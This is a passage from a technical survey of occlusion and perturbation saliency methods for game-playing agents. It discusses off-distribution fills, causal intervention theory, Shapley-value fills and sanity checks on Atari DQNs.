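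They measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer on altered and on intact inputs:

bias = D(answer frequencies on altered inputs ‖ answer frequencies on intact inputs)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which SARFA also uses. If the coin is on each side equally often, agent B's preferred action is "right" half the time. When the coin is overwritten, its preferred action is always "left", so the bias is ln 2, about 0.69. A bias of 0 does not prove that the fill is harmless, because a model that swapped left and right on every altered input would also get 0.

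Sridhar and colleagues tested a lightweight correction on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. They leave the network unchanged and pass its raw outputs z through a linear formula, Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the corrected answer on an altered input matches the original answer on the intact input. On one of the tabular datasets, this reduced the bias from 0.102 to 0.00002, while the model's built-in handling of missing values increased it to 0.213. They conclude that the bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the outputs rather than a deep flaw in what the network has learned.

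The correction would work well in the corridor. Overwriting the coin makes each agent's output constant, so the best formula turns that constant into the overall frequency of "right". If the coin is on each side equally often, this frequency is 0.5, and A, B and C all score 0.48. In a large network, though, the distortion may differ between altered inputs, and a single linear formula can't undo all of it. The corrected score also describes the network together with its correction, which is a slightly different system from an agent that acts without it.

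### Shapes that come from the mask

A program that searches for a good mask can exploit the fill. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, look for a small set of pixels that preserves a classifier's output when random noise replaces all the others. They minimise

D(s) = E[(Φ(x) − Φ(s ⊙ x + (1 − s) ⊙ n))²]

where Φ is the classifier's output, x is the picture, n is the noise, and s marks the pixels to keep, with a limit on how many it may mark. The researchers then tested their masks by keeping the highest-ranked pixels and randomising the rest. The masks did much better than those of established methods, which they took as a sign that they had found the relevant features.

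A later paper, *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022), gives a different interpretation. Wäldchen and colleagues inspected the masks for a photograph of a bird. The pixels that the program had kept formed the outline of a bird's head that was not in the photograph, which they call a "superstimulus". The noise did not depend on which pixels the program kept, so the edge of the kept region stood out against it, and the program could use that edge to draw a shape. The classifier still labeled the image "bird", and the mask got a good score for a feature that the mask itself had created.

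VisionMask also searches for regions that preserve an output against an artificial background, so it could in principle produce the same effect. Its high scores on masked Super Mario frames would not show whether it did. The piranha plant test is more reassuring, at least for that frame, because the plant was in the original picture.

People can also exploit the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that decided by race or gender on real records but behaved harmlessly on the artificial records that explanation methods create. On three datasets about crime and credit, the explanations mostly failed to rank race or gender as the main factor. Like agents B and C, these classifiers show what is possible, not what ordinary training tends to produce. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022)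 proposes a defence and finds SHAP easier to protect than LIME because SHAP's artificial records are more realistic.

### How much of this applies to agents?

The experiments so far in this section used classifiers of pictures, text or tables, but the reason for the problem also applies to agents. Many Atari agents use convolutional networks, the same family as ResNet-50, so an investigator can't simply leave a patch out.

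The sizes of the effects may not carry over to agents. The classifier experiments often removed a quarter of the picture or more, whereas an occlusion map for an agent usually changes one small region at a time. A large black patch is also unusual in a photograph, while black is the normal background in some Atari games. But an agent trained on a single game sees a much narrower range of pictures than an ImageNet classifier does, so a smaller change may make a frame unfamiliar.

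The clearest evidence from an agent comes from Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*. They trained an agent on Breakout until it scored 302 points, then added simple shapes to the screen without changing how the game worked. The agent's score fell almost to zero, even though the shapes covered little or nothing important, apart from some green lines that hid parts of the ball in some frames.

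They then trained a second network to redraw each altered frame in the style of the original game, and gave the redrawn frames to the same agent.

| Shape added to the screen | Score | Score with redrawn frames |
|---|---|---|
| A rectangle the size of a brick | 3 | 362 |
| A square that changes position | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines | 0 | 338 |

This comparison avoids the objection that Hase and colleagues raised against Hooker and colleagues, because the agent is the same throughout. The altered frames still contained the information the agent needed to play well, and it could use that information once the frames looked familiar again. Gamrian and Goldberg used the game score to choose which version of the redrawing network to keep, so the figures in the last column may be slightly too high, but that choice can't explain a rise from 3 points to 362.

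An occlusion test of this agent would have been badly misleading if the fill had resembled one of these shapes. However, the shapes stayed on the screen for the whole game, so small errors could add up. An occlusion score records the response to only one altered frame, so we can't infer from this experiment how large the reaction to a single patch or blur would be. The experiment also covers only one game and one training method. Blüml and colleagues have since found large drops in performance across many kinds of agent when they altered Atari games, although most of their changes affected gameplay as well as appearance.

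Wäldchen and colleagues studied a case closer to the corridor. They trained an agent to play Connect Four, in which two players drop coloured pieces into a grid. The agent receives three numbers for each square, which show whether it holds a red piece, a blue piece or nothing. In normal play, exactly one of the three is 1 and the other two are 0. To hide a piece's colour, the researchers set all three to 0, a combination the agent had never received.

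As they hid more colours, the agent's play against a perfect opponent fell towards the level of random moves. A second agent, which had trained with up to half of the colours hidden, stayed better than random even when all the colours were hidden. The positions of the pieces evidently held some useful information, which the first agent largely failed to use. The gap between the two agents supports the same conclusion as the Breakout result, though it is not an exact measure of the effect of unfamiliarity because the agents had learned different policies.

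If an agent has a memory, one altered frame can also affect how it interprets later ones. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents that learn an internal model of their surroundings and update it with each new frame. On 20 simulated control tasks, the researchers made small pixel changes calculated to do as much damage as possible. Changes were especially harmful when they came early in a run or were frequent. An ordinary blur would probably have a weaker effect because it is not designed to do damage. But covering a region for several frames also makes the agent's memory unfamiliar, and the score then includes the network's reaction to that memory.

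## What counts as a proper intervention on an observation?

An occlusion test is an experiment in which the investigator changes one part of the observation, keeps everything else the same, and looks for a change in the output. Philosophers and statisticians have worked out the conditions such an experiment must meet to support a causal conclusion. These conditions help identify what goes wrong when a strange fill distorts a score.

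The best-known philosophical account comes from James Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003), which treats a cause as something that someone could manipulate to change its effect. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter quote the book's definition of a direct cause. Relative to a chosen set of variables, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all other variables in the set stay fixed.

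An output depends on a set of pixels if some replacement for them changes it, so a positive result proves more than a negative one. If a black patch changes the output, the output depends on the pixels it covers, but if the patch has no effect, a different fill might still change the output. For example, replacing the coin's side with a 0 did not change Agent C's output, but replacing it with a −1 would.

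### Seeing an arrow and setting an arrow

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward uses the example of a barometer. Low air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so a low reading is a good sign that a storm is coming. But pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl expresses this difference in equations. Each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes. To intervene on X, we replace its equation with X = x, where x is a constant, and leave the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(X = x).

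The original corridor agent, A, goes right with probability σ(4x₁) and ignores the arrow. Suppose the coin is on each side equally often. Someone who watches the agent in training and notes what it does when the arrow points right will find

P(right | x₂ = +1) = 0.982

because the coin is then always on the right too. Someone who repaints the arrow to point right, wherever the coin is, will find

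P(right | do(x₂ = +1)) = ½ × 0.982 + ½ × 0.018 = 0.5

The first number makes the arrow look important. The second equals the agent's overall average, so setting the arrow has no effect.

Pearl's operator assumes that the change is perfectly surgical. Woodward lists what a manipulation I has to be like to count as an intervention on X with respect to an effect Y:

- M1: I is the only cause of X, so X no longer depends on whatever determined it before.
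- M2: I does not directly cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M3: Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M4: I leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the route from I through X to Y.

A drug trial without a placebo can violate M2. Patients may recover because a doctor gave them a pill, even if the drug in it does nothing.

### Blacking out a paddle

Suppose an investigator fills the rectangle around the opponent's paddle in Pong with black and records the agent's policy, which is Y.

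We first take X to be the colours of the pixels in that rectangle. The console's memory no longer influences them, so M1 holds. The overwriting affects the network only through those pixels, so M2 holds. The other pixels and the network's memory stay the same, so M4 holds.

M3 needs more care. A program that finds ghosts by template matching covers a spot only if a ghost is there, so the game state both triggers the intervention and affects the output through the rest of the frame. Comparing frames that the program altered with different frames that it left alone would therefore be a mistake. Occlusion methods avoid this by comparing two versions of the same frame.

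Blacking out the rectangle is therefore a clean intervention on its pixels. Woodward defines the effect of changing X from x′ to x as a difference between two settings:

effect = Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B)

B stands for the background circumstances, here the rest of the frame and the network's memory. Occlusion scores are computed from such differences, so they measure a causal effect of the pixels. This is also why Hase and colleagues could say that the replacement unambiguously caused the changed prediction.

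A blur is less clean because the blurred pixels still depend on where the ball is, which breaks M1. It resembles what the causal literature calls a *soft intervention*, which influences a variable without cutting it off from its usual causes. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, notes that researchers can learn about causes from soft interventions if they use them correctly. With a blur, they need to remember that a score may be low because the ball is still partly visible.

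Now let X be the variable "the opponent's paddle is in the picture", with values yes and no. M1 still holds. But unless the court is black, the investigator has also added a black rectangle with four edges. The network may react to this rectangle whether or not it reacts to the missing paddle, so M2 fails. M4 also fails, because "there is a black rectangle in the picture" is another possible cause of the output, and its value has changed from no to yes.

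A manipulation is *fat-handed* if it changes other causes of the outcome along with its target. Atrey and colleagues credit the term to a 2005 paper by Scheines. Covering the paddle with the colour of the court would be much closer to a clean intervention because it would add no visible rectangle, but it too would be fat-handed if the patch also covered the ball.

The same intervention, with the same results, can therefore support the claim that the colours of these pixels affected the policy without supporting the claim that the presence of the paddle did. The second claim is usually the one people want to make from a saliency map.

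### Is the paddle anything more than its pixels?

Someone could object that this distinction is artificial, because the paddle in the picture is made of pixels, and removing it means changing those pixels to some other colour.

Philosophers say that the paddle *supervenes* on the pixels, meaning that it can't change unless they do. Taken strictly, M2 would then rule out every intervention on the paddle, since they all reach the network through the pixels. Woodward revised the condition in 2011 to deal with such cases. In Baumgartner and Gebharter's statement of the revision, a route from I to Y may pass through X or through a variable related to X by supervenience. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), Woodward argues that the stricter rule would leave higher-level variables with no effects.

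The revision seems to allow the black patch, because black pixels could be what the paddle's absence consists of in this case. But the paddle would also be absent if those pixels were grey or the colour of the court, and the network may respond differently to each colour.

Dong describes the same problem in medicine. Total cholesterol consists mainly of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A diet trial that holds patients at a certain total does not determine how much of each they have, and different mixtures may have very different effects. "The effect of total cholesterol on heart disease" is therefore ambiguous, even in an otherwise sound trial.

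"Paddle absent" is ambiguous in the same way. Dong accepts some ambiguity in exchange for convenient variables, and it would do little harm here if all reasonable fills gave similar scores. Jain and colleagues found that they did not for ResNet-50. So whether we call the black rectangle a second cause or one of many ways for the paddle to be absent, the score has no clear meaning until the investigator names the fill.

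### Removed in favour of what?

Woodward's formula for an effect contains two settings, x and x′. Woodward (2007) likewise writes in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* that a cause makes a difference "in comparison with some appropriately chosen alternative". Saying that part of an observation was "removed" does not specify that alternative.

The corridor agents A, B and C show how much the result depends on the choice of alternative. When the coin is on the right, we can compare an agent's probability of going right with its probability under two different alternatives.

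| Agent | Coin on the right rather than the left | Coin on the right rather than coded 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.96 | 0 |

All six numbers are correct causal effects of x₁. The first column compares two possible corridors, and the second compares a real corridor with the code for "missing".

Overwriting x₁ with 0 meets all four of Woodward's conditions but can still produce an off-distribution input, so the conditions alone do not answer the objection about unfamiliar observations. Conversely, moving a player to another part of the screen may produce a frame that looks ordinary, but it changes the player's distance from every enemy at once, which is fat-handed if the claim is about one of those enemies. An investigator has to check both whether the intervention changed anything else and whether the agent could encounter the resulting observation.

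Philosophers disagree about whether an intervention has to be possible. Woodward distinguishes interventions, which must be possible in a broad sense, from simply setting a variable to any value. There may be no physical way to change the moon's pull on the sea without disturbing the tides by some other route, but we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen if the pull changed, and Woodward thinks this is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* describes a rival proposal by Alexander Reutlinger, who would drop the requirement and imagine that a small miracle sets the variable.

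The liberal view seems right for claims about what a network computes, because we can feed the network any array of numbers and observe its output. Claims about an agent in a game also require us to specify how the game would proceed. To say what the Pong agent would do without an opponent, we would have to decide whether the ball flies off the left side and whether the rally ends, and we can't settle either question by erasing the opponent from a frame. We don't have this problem when we ask what the agent would do if the opponent stood lower.

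### Three classes of intervention

Atrey and colleagues draw the agent and its game as a causal graph, with arrows running from causes to effects:

game state → pixels → network → scores for the actions → action

In an ordinary game, the game state is the only cause of the pixels. A saliency method adds a second cause, labeled M, with its own arrow into "pixels" in the causal diagram.

They then sort interventions by whether they change the pixels, the game state, or *semantic concepts*, which are the things people talk about when they explain a game, such as a tunnel or an enemy.

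| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concepts of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | stay | stay | noise that fools a network but that people can't see |
| Semantics-preserving | change | change | stay | reflecting the scene |
| Fat-hand | change | change | change | moving the player to a new position |

They place most saliency methods in the first class. Changing pixels does not guarantee a change in any concept, so they recommend semantics-preserving interventions for testing claims about behaviour. They ran such tests on two Atari games.

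The second and third classes depend on which concepts someone has chosen. Reflecting a Breakout screen keeps the tunnel in the wall but changes which side it is on, so the reflection is semantics-preserving for a claim about tunnels in general and fat-handed for a claim about tunnels on the left.

The blacked-out paddle doesn't fit neatly into any of the three classes. The game state stays the same, which suggests a distortion. But a person looking at the picture would say the paddle has gone, so a concept has changed, and the table has no row for a changed concept with an unchanged state. Atrey and colleagues allow that methods that mask whole objects may fall outside the first class. The table also uses "fat-hand" somewhat more narrowly than causal modelling does, applying it only when the game state changes. By Woodward's conditions, the black patch is fat-handed with respect to the paddle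 even though the console's memory is untouched.

### Sharing out the credit

Researchers who compute *Shapley values* have long disputed which alternative to use. Lloyd Shapley proposed these values in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payout among the members of a team. When they are used to explain a network, the features are the team members and the network's output is the payout.

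Let v(S) be the agent's average output when it receives only the features in a set S. Imagine that we reveal the features one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in v at the moment we reveal it:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S without i

Here n is the number of features and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

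Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, lists four requirements that only this formula meets:

- The values add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output.
- A feature that never changes v gets 0.
- Two features that always contribute equally get the same value.
- If we add two games together, each feature's values add up too.

Occlusion that hides one region at a time uses only the last step of this process, v(all features) − v(all except i), so it gives 0 to both the ball and the opponent's paddle when seeing either one is enough for the agent. The Shapley value also counts the orders in which one is added before the other and makes the whole difference, so each gets ½. A frame with 256 patches has 2²⁵⁶ subsets, which is too many to evaluate, so programs have to estimate Shapley values from a sample.

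The formula doesn't determine what v(S) is when some features are missing, and there are two common ways to fill the gaps:

- A *marginal fill* draws the missing features from their overall distribution and ignores the features that remain.
- A *conditional fill* draws them from their distribution given the features that remain.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) add a third version, which replaces features with a fixed reference such as zeros, as black patches do. They point out that the marginal and conditional versions agree only if the features are independent. Features in a game rarely are. In Pong, for example, the position of the opponent's paddle is related to the position of the ball.

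### Coin and arrow on the right

Agent A stands in a corridor with both the coin and the arrow on the right. As before, in training the coin is on each side equally often and the arrow always points to it. Each entry below is v(S), the average probability of going right.

| Features the agent receives | Marginal fill | Conditional fill |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin only | 0.982 | 0.982 |
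| Arrow only | 0.5 | 0.982 |
| Both | 0.982 | 0.982 |

The two fills differ only in the third row. There, half the time, the marginal fill puts the coin on the left even though the arrow points right. The conditional fill takes the arrow into account, so it always puts the coin on the right.

We can reveal the two features in either order. With the marginal fill, revealing the coin raises the output by 0.482 in both orders and revealing the arrow never changes it, so the coin gets 0.48 of credit and the arrow gets 0. With the conditional fill, whichever feature comes first raises the output by 0.482 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.24, even though the agent never uses the arrow.

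Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an almost identical example to argue for the marginal fill. They distinguish a feature of the world, such as where the coin is, from the number that someone feeds into the program. The program's output depends only on those numbers. Setting one of them leaves the others free to vary as they normally do, so

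E[output | do(the features in S)] = the average output with a marginal fill

The 0.5 and 0.982 in the third row match the numbers we got from setting the arrow and from seeing it. In Pearl's terms, the marginal fill is an intervention on the features that the agent keeps, while the conditional fill is only an observation of them.

SHAP is the software that made Shapley values popular. Its inventors, Lundberg and Lee, considered the conditional version ideal but used the marginal one because it was easier to compute, according to Janzing and colleagues. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the correct one, and they wrote partly to discourage attempts to improve on it.

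The case for the conditional fill is that it avoids impossible inputs. Rozenfeld gives the example of a dataset that records people's ages and whether they have a driving licence. A marginal fill might give a licence to someone under 16, so the model would be run on a person who can't exist. Christopher Frye and colleagues are among those who prefer to condition on what is observed. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) explains that they do so to keep explanations on the "data manifold", roughly the region of inputs that the data occupy.

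The worry is serious for agents that play from pixels, because a marginal fill that copies a patch from another frame can leave half a paddle on the screen or add a second ball.

### What each fill is right about

The two other policies that match agent A in training, σ(4x₂) and σ(2x₁ + 2x₂), help show what each fill measures. The table gives the Shapley values, again with both features on the right.

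| P(right) | Marginal: coin | Marginal: arrow | Conditional: coin | Conditional: arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(4x₁) | 0.48 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| σ(4x₂) | 0 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| σ(2x₁ + 2x₂) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The marginal fill distinguishes the three policies. The conditional fill can't, because it runs each policy only on observations from training, where all three give the same outputs. That restriction also keeps strange reactions to observations outside training from affecting its results. The conditional fill correctly shows that the arrow alone predicts the agent's actions as well as the coin alone does, but this is information about the features and doesn't tell us which one the network uses.

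According to Rozenfeld, the arrow gets 0.24 because the conditional result averages two causal accounts. In one, the coin determines the arrow and gets all the credit, and in the other, the arrow determines the coin and gets all the credit. The second account is false, because repainting the arrow doesn't move the coin.

Under conditional Shapley values, an unused feature gets more credit as its correlation with a used one increases. Rozenfeld shows this for a linear model whose features have mean 0 and variance 1. If the model uses only X₂, with weight β, the conditional Shapley value of X₁ is (ρ/2)βx₁, where ρ is the correlation between the two features. If the Pong agent described by Delfosse and colleagues responded linearly to the opponent's height and ignored the ball, the ball would still get about half the credit at a correlation of 0.99.

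A conditional fill causes a different problem for ordinary occlusion, which hides one feature at a time. If we cover the coin, the fill uses the arrow to put the coin back where it was. The output stays the same and the coin scores 0. The arrow also scores 0 when we cover it, so neither feature appears to matter.

The marginal fill has the weakness that its critics say it has. Consider a fourth agent that behaves like the others in training but goes left whenever the coin and the arrow disagree:

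P(right) = σ(4x₁ − 4(1 − x₁x₂))

For this agent, the marginal fill gives the coin a score of 0.25 and the arrow 0.24. These scores are informative if someone could paint an arrow that points away from the coin, because the agent would respond to the arrow in such a corridor. If no such corridor could exist, the scores show only how the agent reacts to an impossible input, and by our definition it does not rely on the arrow separately from the coin.

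Rozenfeld calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed and describes the marginal approach's problems as practical. This is convincing as an argument about what the word "intervention" means. But an unfamiliar input can produce the whole score, which is more than a practical problem for anyone who wants to know what an agent relies on. The marginal fill gives a good answer if the agent could encounter the mixed observations, which investigators have to establish for each game. Rozenfeld also reports a compromise by Chen and colleagues, who recommend the marginal fill for explanations that are "true to the model" and the conditional fill for those that are "true to the data".

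### Causes inside the game

Both fills leave out how the features influence one another. Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the season and the temperature. Suppose the model uses only the temperature, and it is 13 degrees on both an autumn day and a winter day. A marginal fill gives the same explanation for both forecasts, even though 13 degrees is warm for winter and the season partly determines the temperature.

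Heskes and colleagues compute *causal Shapley values* by applying the do-operator to the features in the world. Setting one feature changes the features it causes but not the features that cause it. They draw the missing features from the resulting distribution, which lets them split each score into the feature's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through other features.

To apply this to the corridor, we have to specify how the arrow came to match the coin. Suppose a painter looks where the coin is and then paints the arrow, and the agent follows the arrow. Moving the coin before the painter arrives changes the arrow, which changes the agent's choice. The coin and the arrow now get 0.24 each, and the coin's share is entirely indirect.

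Suppose instead that the painter first picks a side and then puts both the coin and the arrow there. Moving the coin afterwards does not affect the arrow, so the coin gets 0 and the arrow gets 0.48. The network and the training frequencies are the same in both cases, and only the causal story differs. Agent A, which uses the coin, gets 0.48 for the coin and 0 for the arrow under either story.

A version that reveals causes before their effects would give all 0.48 to the coin in the first story, even though the agent never uses the coin directly. Heskes and colleagues think the choice between the two versions may depend on context, since people often give most of the credit to whatever started a chain of events.

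If a Pong agent used only the opponent's paddle, a marginal fill over the objects' positions would give the ball no credit. A causal Shapley value would give it some, because moving the ball moves the opponent, whose position changes the agent's action. The marginal fill is the right choice for finding what the network responds to, and the causal Shapley value for finding what in the game steers the agent.

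Neither answer shows that the agent's response is well founded. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the familiar example of ice cream and drowning. A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales will predict more drownings if someone enters a higher sales figure, even though ice cream sales don't cause drownings. An agent's value estimate is also a forecast. If it falls when an object disappears from the picture, the forecast depends on the object, but the object may play no part in causing the reward.

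Causal Shapley values also require knowledge of the causal graph, which is the hardest part in many applications. Heskes and colleagues designed their method to work with partial knowledge. The graph is easier to obtain for game-playing agents, because the game's code contains the rules that connect the ball to the opponent.

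## Which sanity checks do occlusion maps pass?

In the corridor, we can compare a score with the agent's formula. Nobody has such a formula for a network that plays Pong, and a map that looks sensible may still be wrong about the network. Researchers therefore check maps indirectly. They scramble the network's weights and see whether the map changes, delete or restore pixels in the order the map ranks them, or set up a case where they already know what the map should highlight.

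### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed *parameter randomisation*, which replaces a network's weights with random numbers and checks whether the map changes. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same can't show what the network learned.

The cascading version of the check randomises the output layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input, producing a new map at each stage. The independent version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained. Both versions compare each new map with the original using several measures, including Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the two maps rank the pixels, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch.

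"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested gradient-based methods, mostly on image classifiers, by replacing the network's learned weights with random values. Plain gradient maps changed a great deal. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however much of the network was randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that outlines objects without using a neural network. This failure is hard to notice by eye because the outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird".

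A pass shows at most that the map depends on the weights. Sarpong and Commey call the check necessary but not sufficient. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that a useless method can get an almost perfect result. Two maps have a very low expected SSIM if their pixels are uncorrelated, so a program that ignores the network and draws new random noise each time passes easily.

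They also doubt that failing a randomisation test always means a method is unfaithful. Suppose the lower layers of a classifier don't respond to the surface of a lake. Then no output layer on top of them can respond to it either, so a faithful map should give the surface a score near 0 both before and after someone randomises the output layer. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did poorly under randomisation but clearly better than plain gradients in an occlusion test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the task, since guided backpropagation passed when each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. A failure is therefore a good reason to look for the cause, but isn't enough to reject the method.

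### Five methods and four Atari agents

Huber and colleagues randomised agents' networks to test occlusion maps, which none of these experiments did. As far as they know, they were the first to compare removal methods in this way for any kind of model.

The researchers trained one deep Q-network (DQN) on each of four Atari games: Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. A DQN receives the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and estimates a value for every action. DQNs play Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two games badly. For 1,000 states of each game, the researchers made maps with five methods: occlusion sensitivity, the blur method, SARFA, RISE and LIME. They ran LIME with three ways of dividing the frame into regions.

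They then randomised each network from the output layer downwards and compared the maps using rank correlation, SSIM and a measure of whether the edges in two maps run in the same directions. They counted maps that differed only in sign as similar. To check that unrelated maps would score low, they also compared pairs of purely random maps, whose average similarity was below 0.04 on every measure.

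Most of the methods depended on the weights about as strongly as the best gradient methods do. LIME's maps kept similar edges after randomisation, but this probably isn't a real failure. LIME gives every pixel in a region the same score, and the regions come from the frame, not the network, so their borders don't change when the weights do.

The blur method's maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, which is a problem because that layer turns what the network has detected into values for the actions.

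The blur method differs from occlusion sensitivity in its fill and scoring formula, so Huber and colleagues changed one at a time. Replacing the blurred circles with black ones made hardly any difference. Keeping the blur but scoring only the chosen action, as occlusion sensitivity does, made the maps depend far more on the output layer, so the formula was at fault.

Their explanation is that a score covering all actions picks up any general disturbance in the output layer. The formula supports this, because the blur method adds up the squared changes in all the outputs, regardless of which output belongs to which action. If we swapped the output weights for "up" and "down", the agent would choose "up" where it used to choose "down" and vice versa, but its map would be exactly the same, whereas a score for "up" alone would change.

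Random weights have a similar effect. Let h be the activity of the last hidden layer and W the output weights, so that a removal changes the outputs by W(h − h′). If the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², then

average of ½‖W(h − h′)‖² = ½nσ²‖h − h′‖²

where n is the number of actions and the average is over all possible draws of W. Apart from a constant, this is the size of the change in the hidden layer, which the randomisation has not touched. The change in a single action's value averages 0 over the same draws, because it is as likely to go up as down.

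Binder and colleagues argue that even a good map should keep some of its structure when only the output layer is random. But the repaired version used the same blur on the same networks and its maps changed much more, so this effect can't explain most of the original's stability. Puri and colleagues had used chess positions to argue against scoring all actions together, and the measurements from the randomisation check support their objection.

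### Deleting and restoring pixels

A map can depend on every weight in the network and still rank the pixels badly. The deletion and insertion scores, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with RISE, test the ranking. A program removes pixels from the frame, or restores them to an empty or blurred one, starting with the most important. Either score is the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly the average output:

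score = (f₀ + f₁ + … + fₙ) / (n + 1)

where fₖ is the output after step k. As *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) explains, a low score is good for deletion and a high one for insertion.

Both measures need a fill for the missing pixels, so they have all the difficulties that come with a fill. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined how much such choices matter. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and ranked four saliency methods with a measure similar to deletion. The gradient multiplied by the input ranked best when they replaced the pixels with the dataset's average colour, but a version of SHAP ranked best when they used random colours.

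They also removed the least important pixels first, so that a good map should leave the output almost unchanged. This reversed the ranking of the methods. The edge detector, a baseline that doesn't use the network, was now one of the two best. Edge detectors give low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting those areas in the average colour removes little that the classifier needs.

The rankings also varied from picture to picture. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every picture and 0 if the orders are random. Values below 0.65 are usually considered unreliable, and the highest they found was 0.48. They tested only one network and one dataset, and present the results as proof only that such measures can be unreliable.

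*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) reports a similar problem with a larger classifier. A random mask got a deletion score of 0.13, while two versions of the paper's own method got 0.13, which is no better, and 0.21, which is worse. Someone using only deletion would therefore have rejected the method. On insertion with a blurred background, the same two versions scored 0.79 and 0.85, far above the random mask's 0.31.

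Occlusion maps also have an advantage on these tests that is unrelated to accuracy. *Believe The HiPe* (2021), which introduced a faster removal method, points out that its maps should do well on insertion because the map and the test alter the picture in similar ways. If a classifier reacts strangely to grey patches, the reaction will show up in an occlusion map made with them, and the map will then score well on a deletion test that uses grey pixels. Huber and colleagues left deletion out of their benchmark because they considered it too similar to how removal methods make their maps.

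### Black fill and random fill in Frostbite

Insertion tests had the same problem. In the Atari benchmark, Huber and colleagues began with a completely covered frame and restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the picture. They ran the test once with a black cover and once with a random brightness for each covered pixel. As a baseline, they scored maps of random numbers.

Before the test, the researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings on ten frames from Pac-Man and kept those that did best on insertion while taking no more than three seconds per map. Each method was therefore tested with settings chosen for that test. For occlusion sensitivity, the best setting was a black patch two pixels wide.

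The table gives the results for Frostbite when the measured output is the value of the chosen action. The researchers divided each curve by the agent's value for the intact frame, so every curve ends at 1.

| Map | Test with black fill | Test with random fill |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| Occlusion with grey patches | 0.50 | 3.54 |
| Blur method | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Random map | 0.51 | 0.88 |

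Occlusion with black patches is eleven times as good as a random map on the black test, but worse than a random map on the random test. Grey patches reverse both results, although the agent, frames and formula are the same. The blur method, which uses a soft fill meant to avoid such effects, is close to the random map on both tests.

The best score is also oddly high. If every curve ends at 1, an average of 5.65 means that the agent valued partly uncovered frames several times as highly as the complete frame. Some of the excess may be reasonable, since the agent can expect more reward when there are no enemies on the screen. But a mostly black screen with a few restored pixels does not occur in Frostbite, so the agent's values for such screens are responses to off-distribution input. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes valued even a completely covered frame more highly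 than the original. A map can therefore get a high insertion score by highlighting the pixels that most inflate the agent's value estimate when the rest of the screen is black.

They conclude that each map shows how sensitive the agent is to one type of alteration. They advise researchers to decide which alteration is meaningful for their question, then choose the method and settings to fit. In Pac-Man, for example, the background is black, so a black patch comes close to deleting an object. This is sound advice, but it means the score can't be used to choose the fill, so the researcher has to know already which fill makes sense.

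### The value of the state and the value of the action

A DQN's output for an action combines two things: how good the situation is in general, and how much better or worse this action is than the others. Huber and colleagues measured them separately. For the value of the state, they used the chosen action's value Q(s, a), as in the table above. For the value of the action, they used an estimate of its *advantage*:

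A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, ·) over all actions

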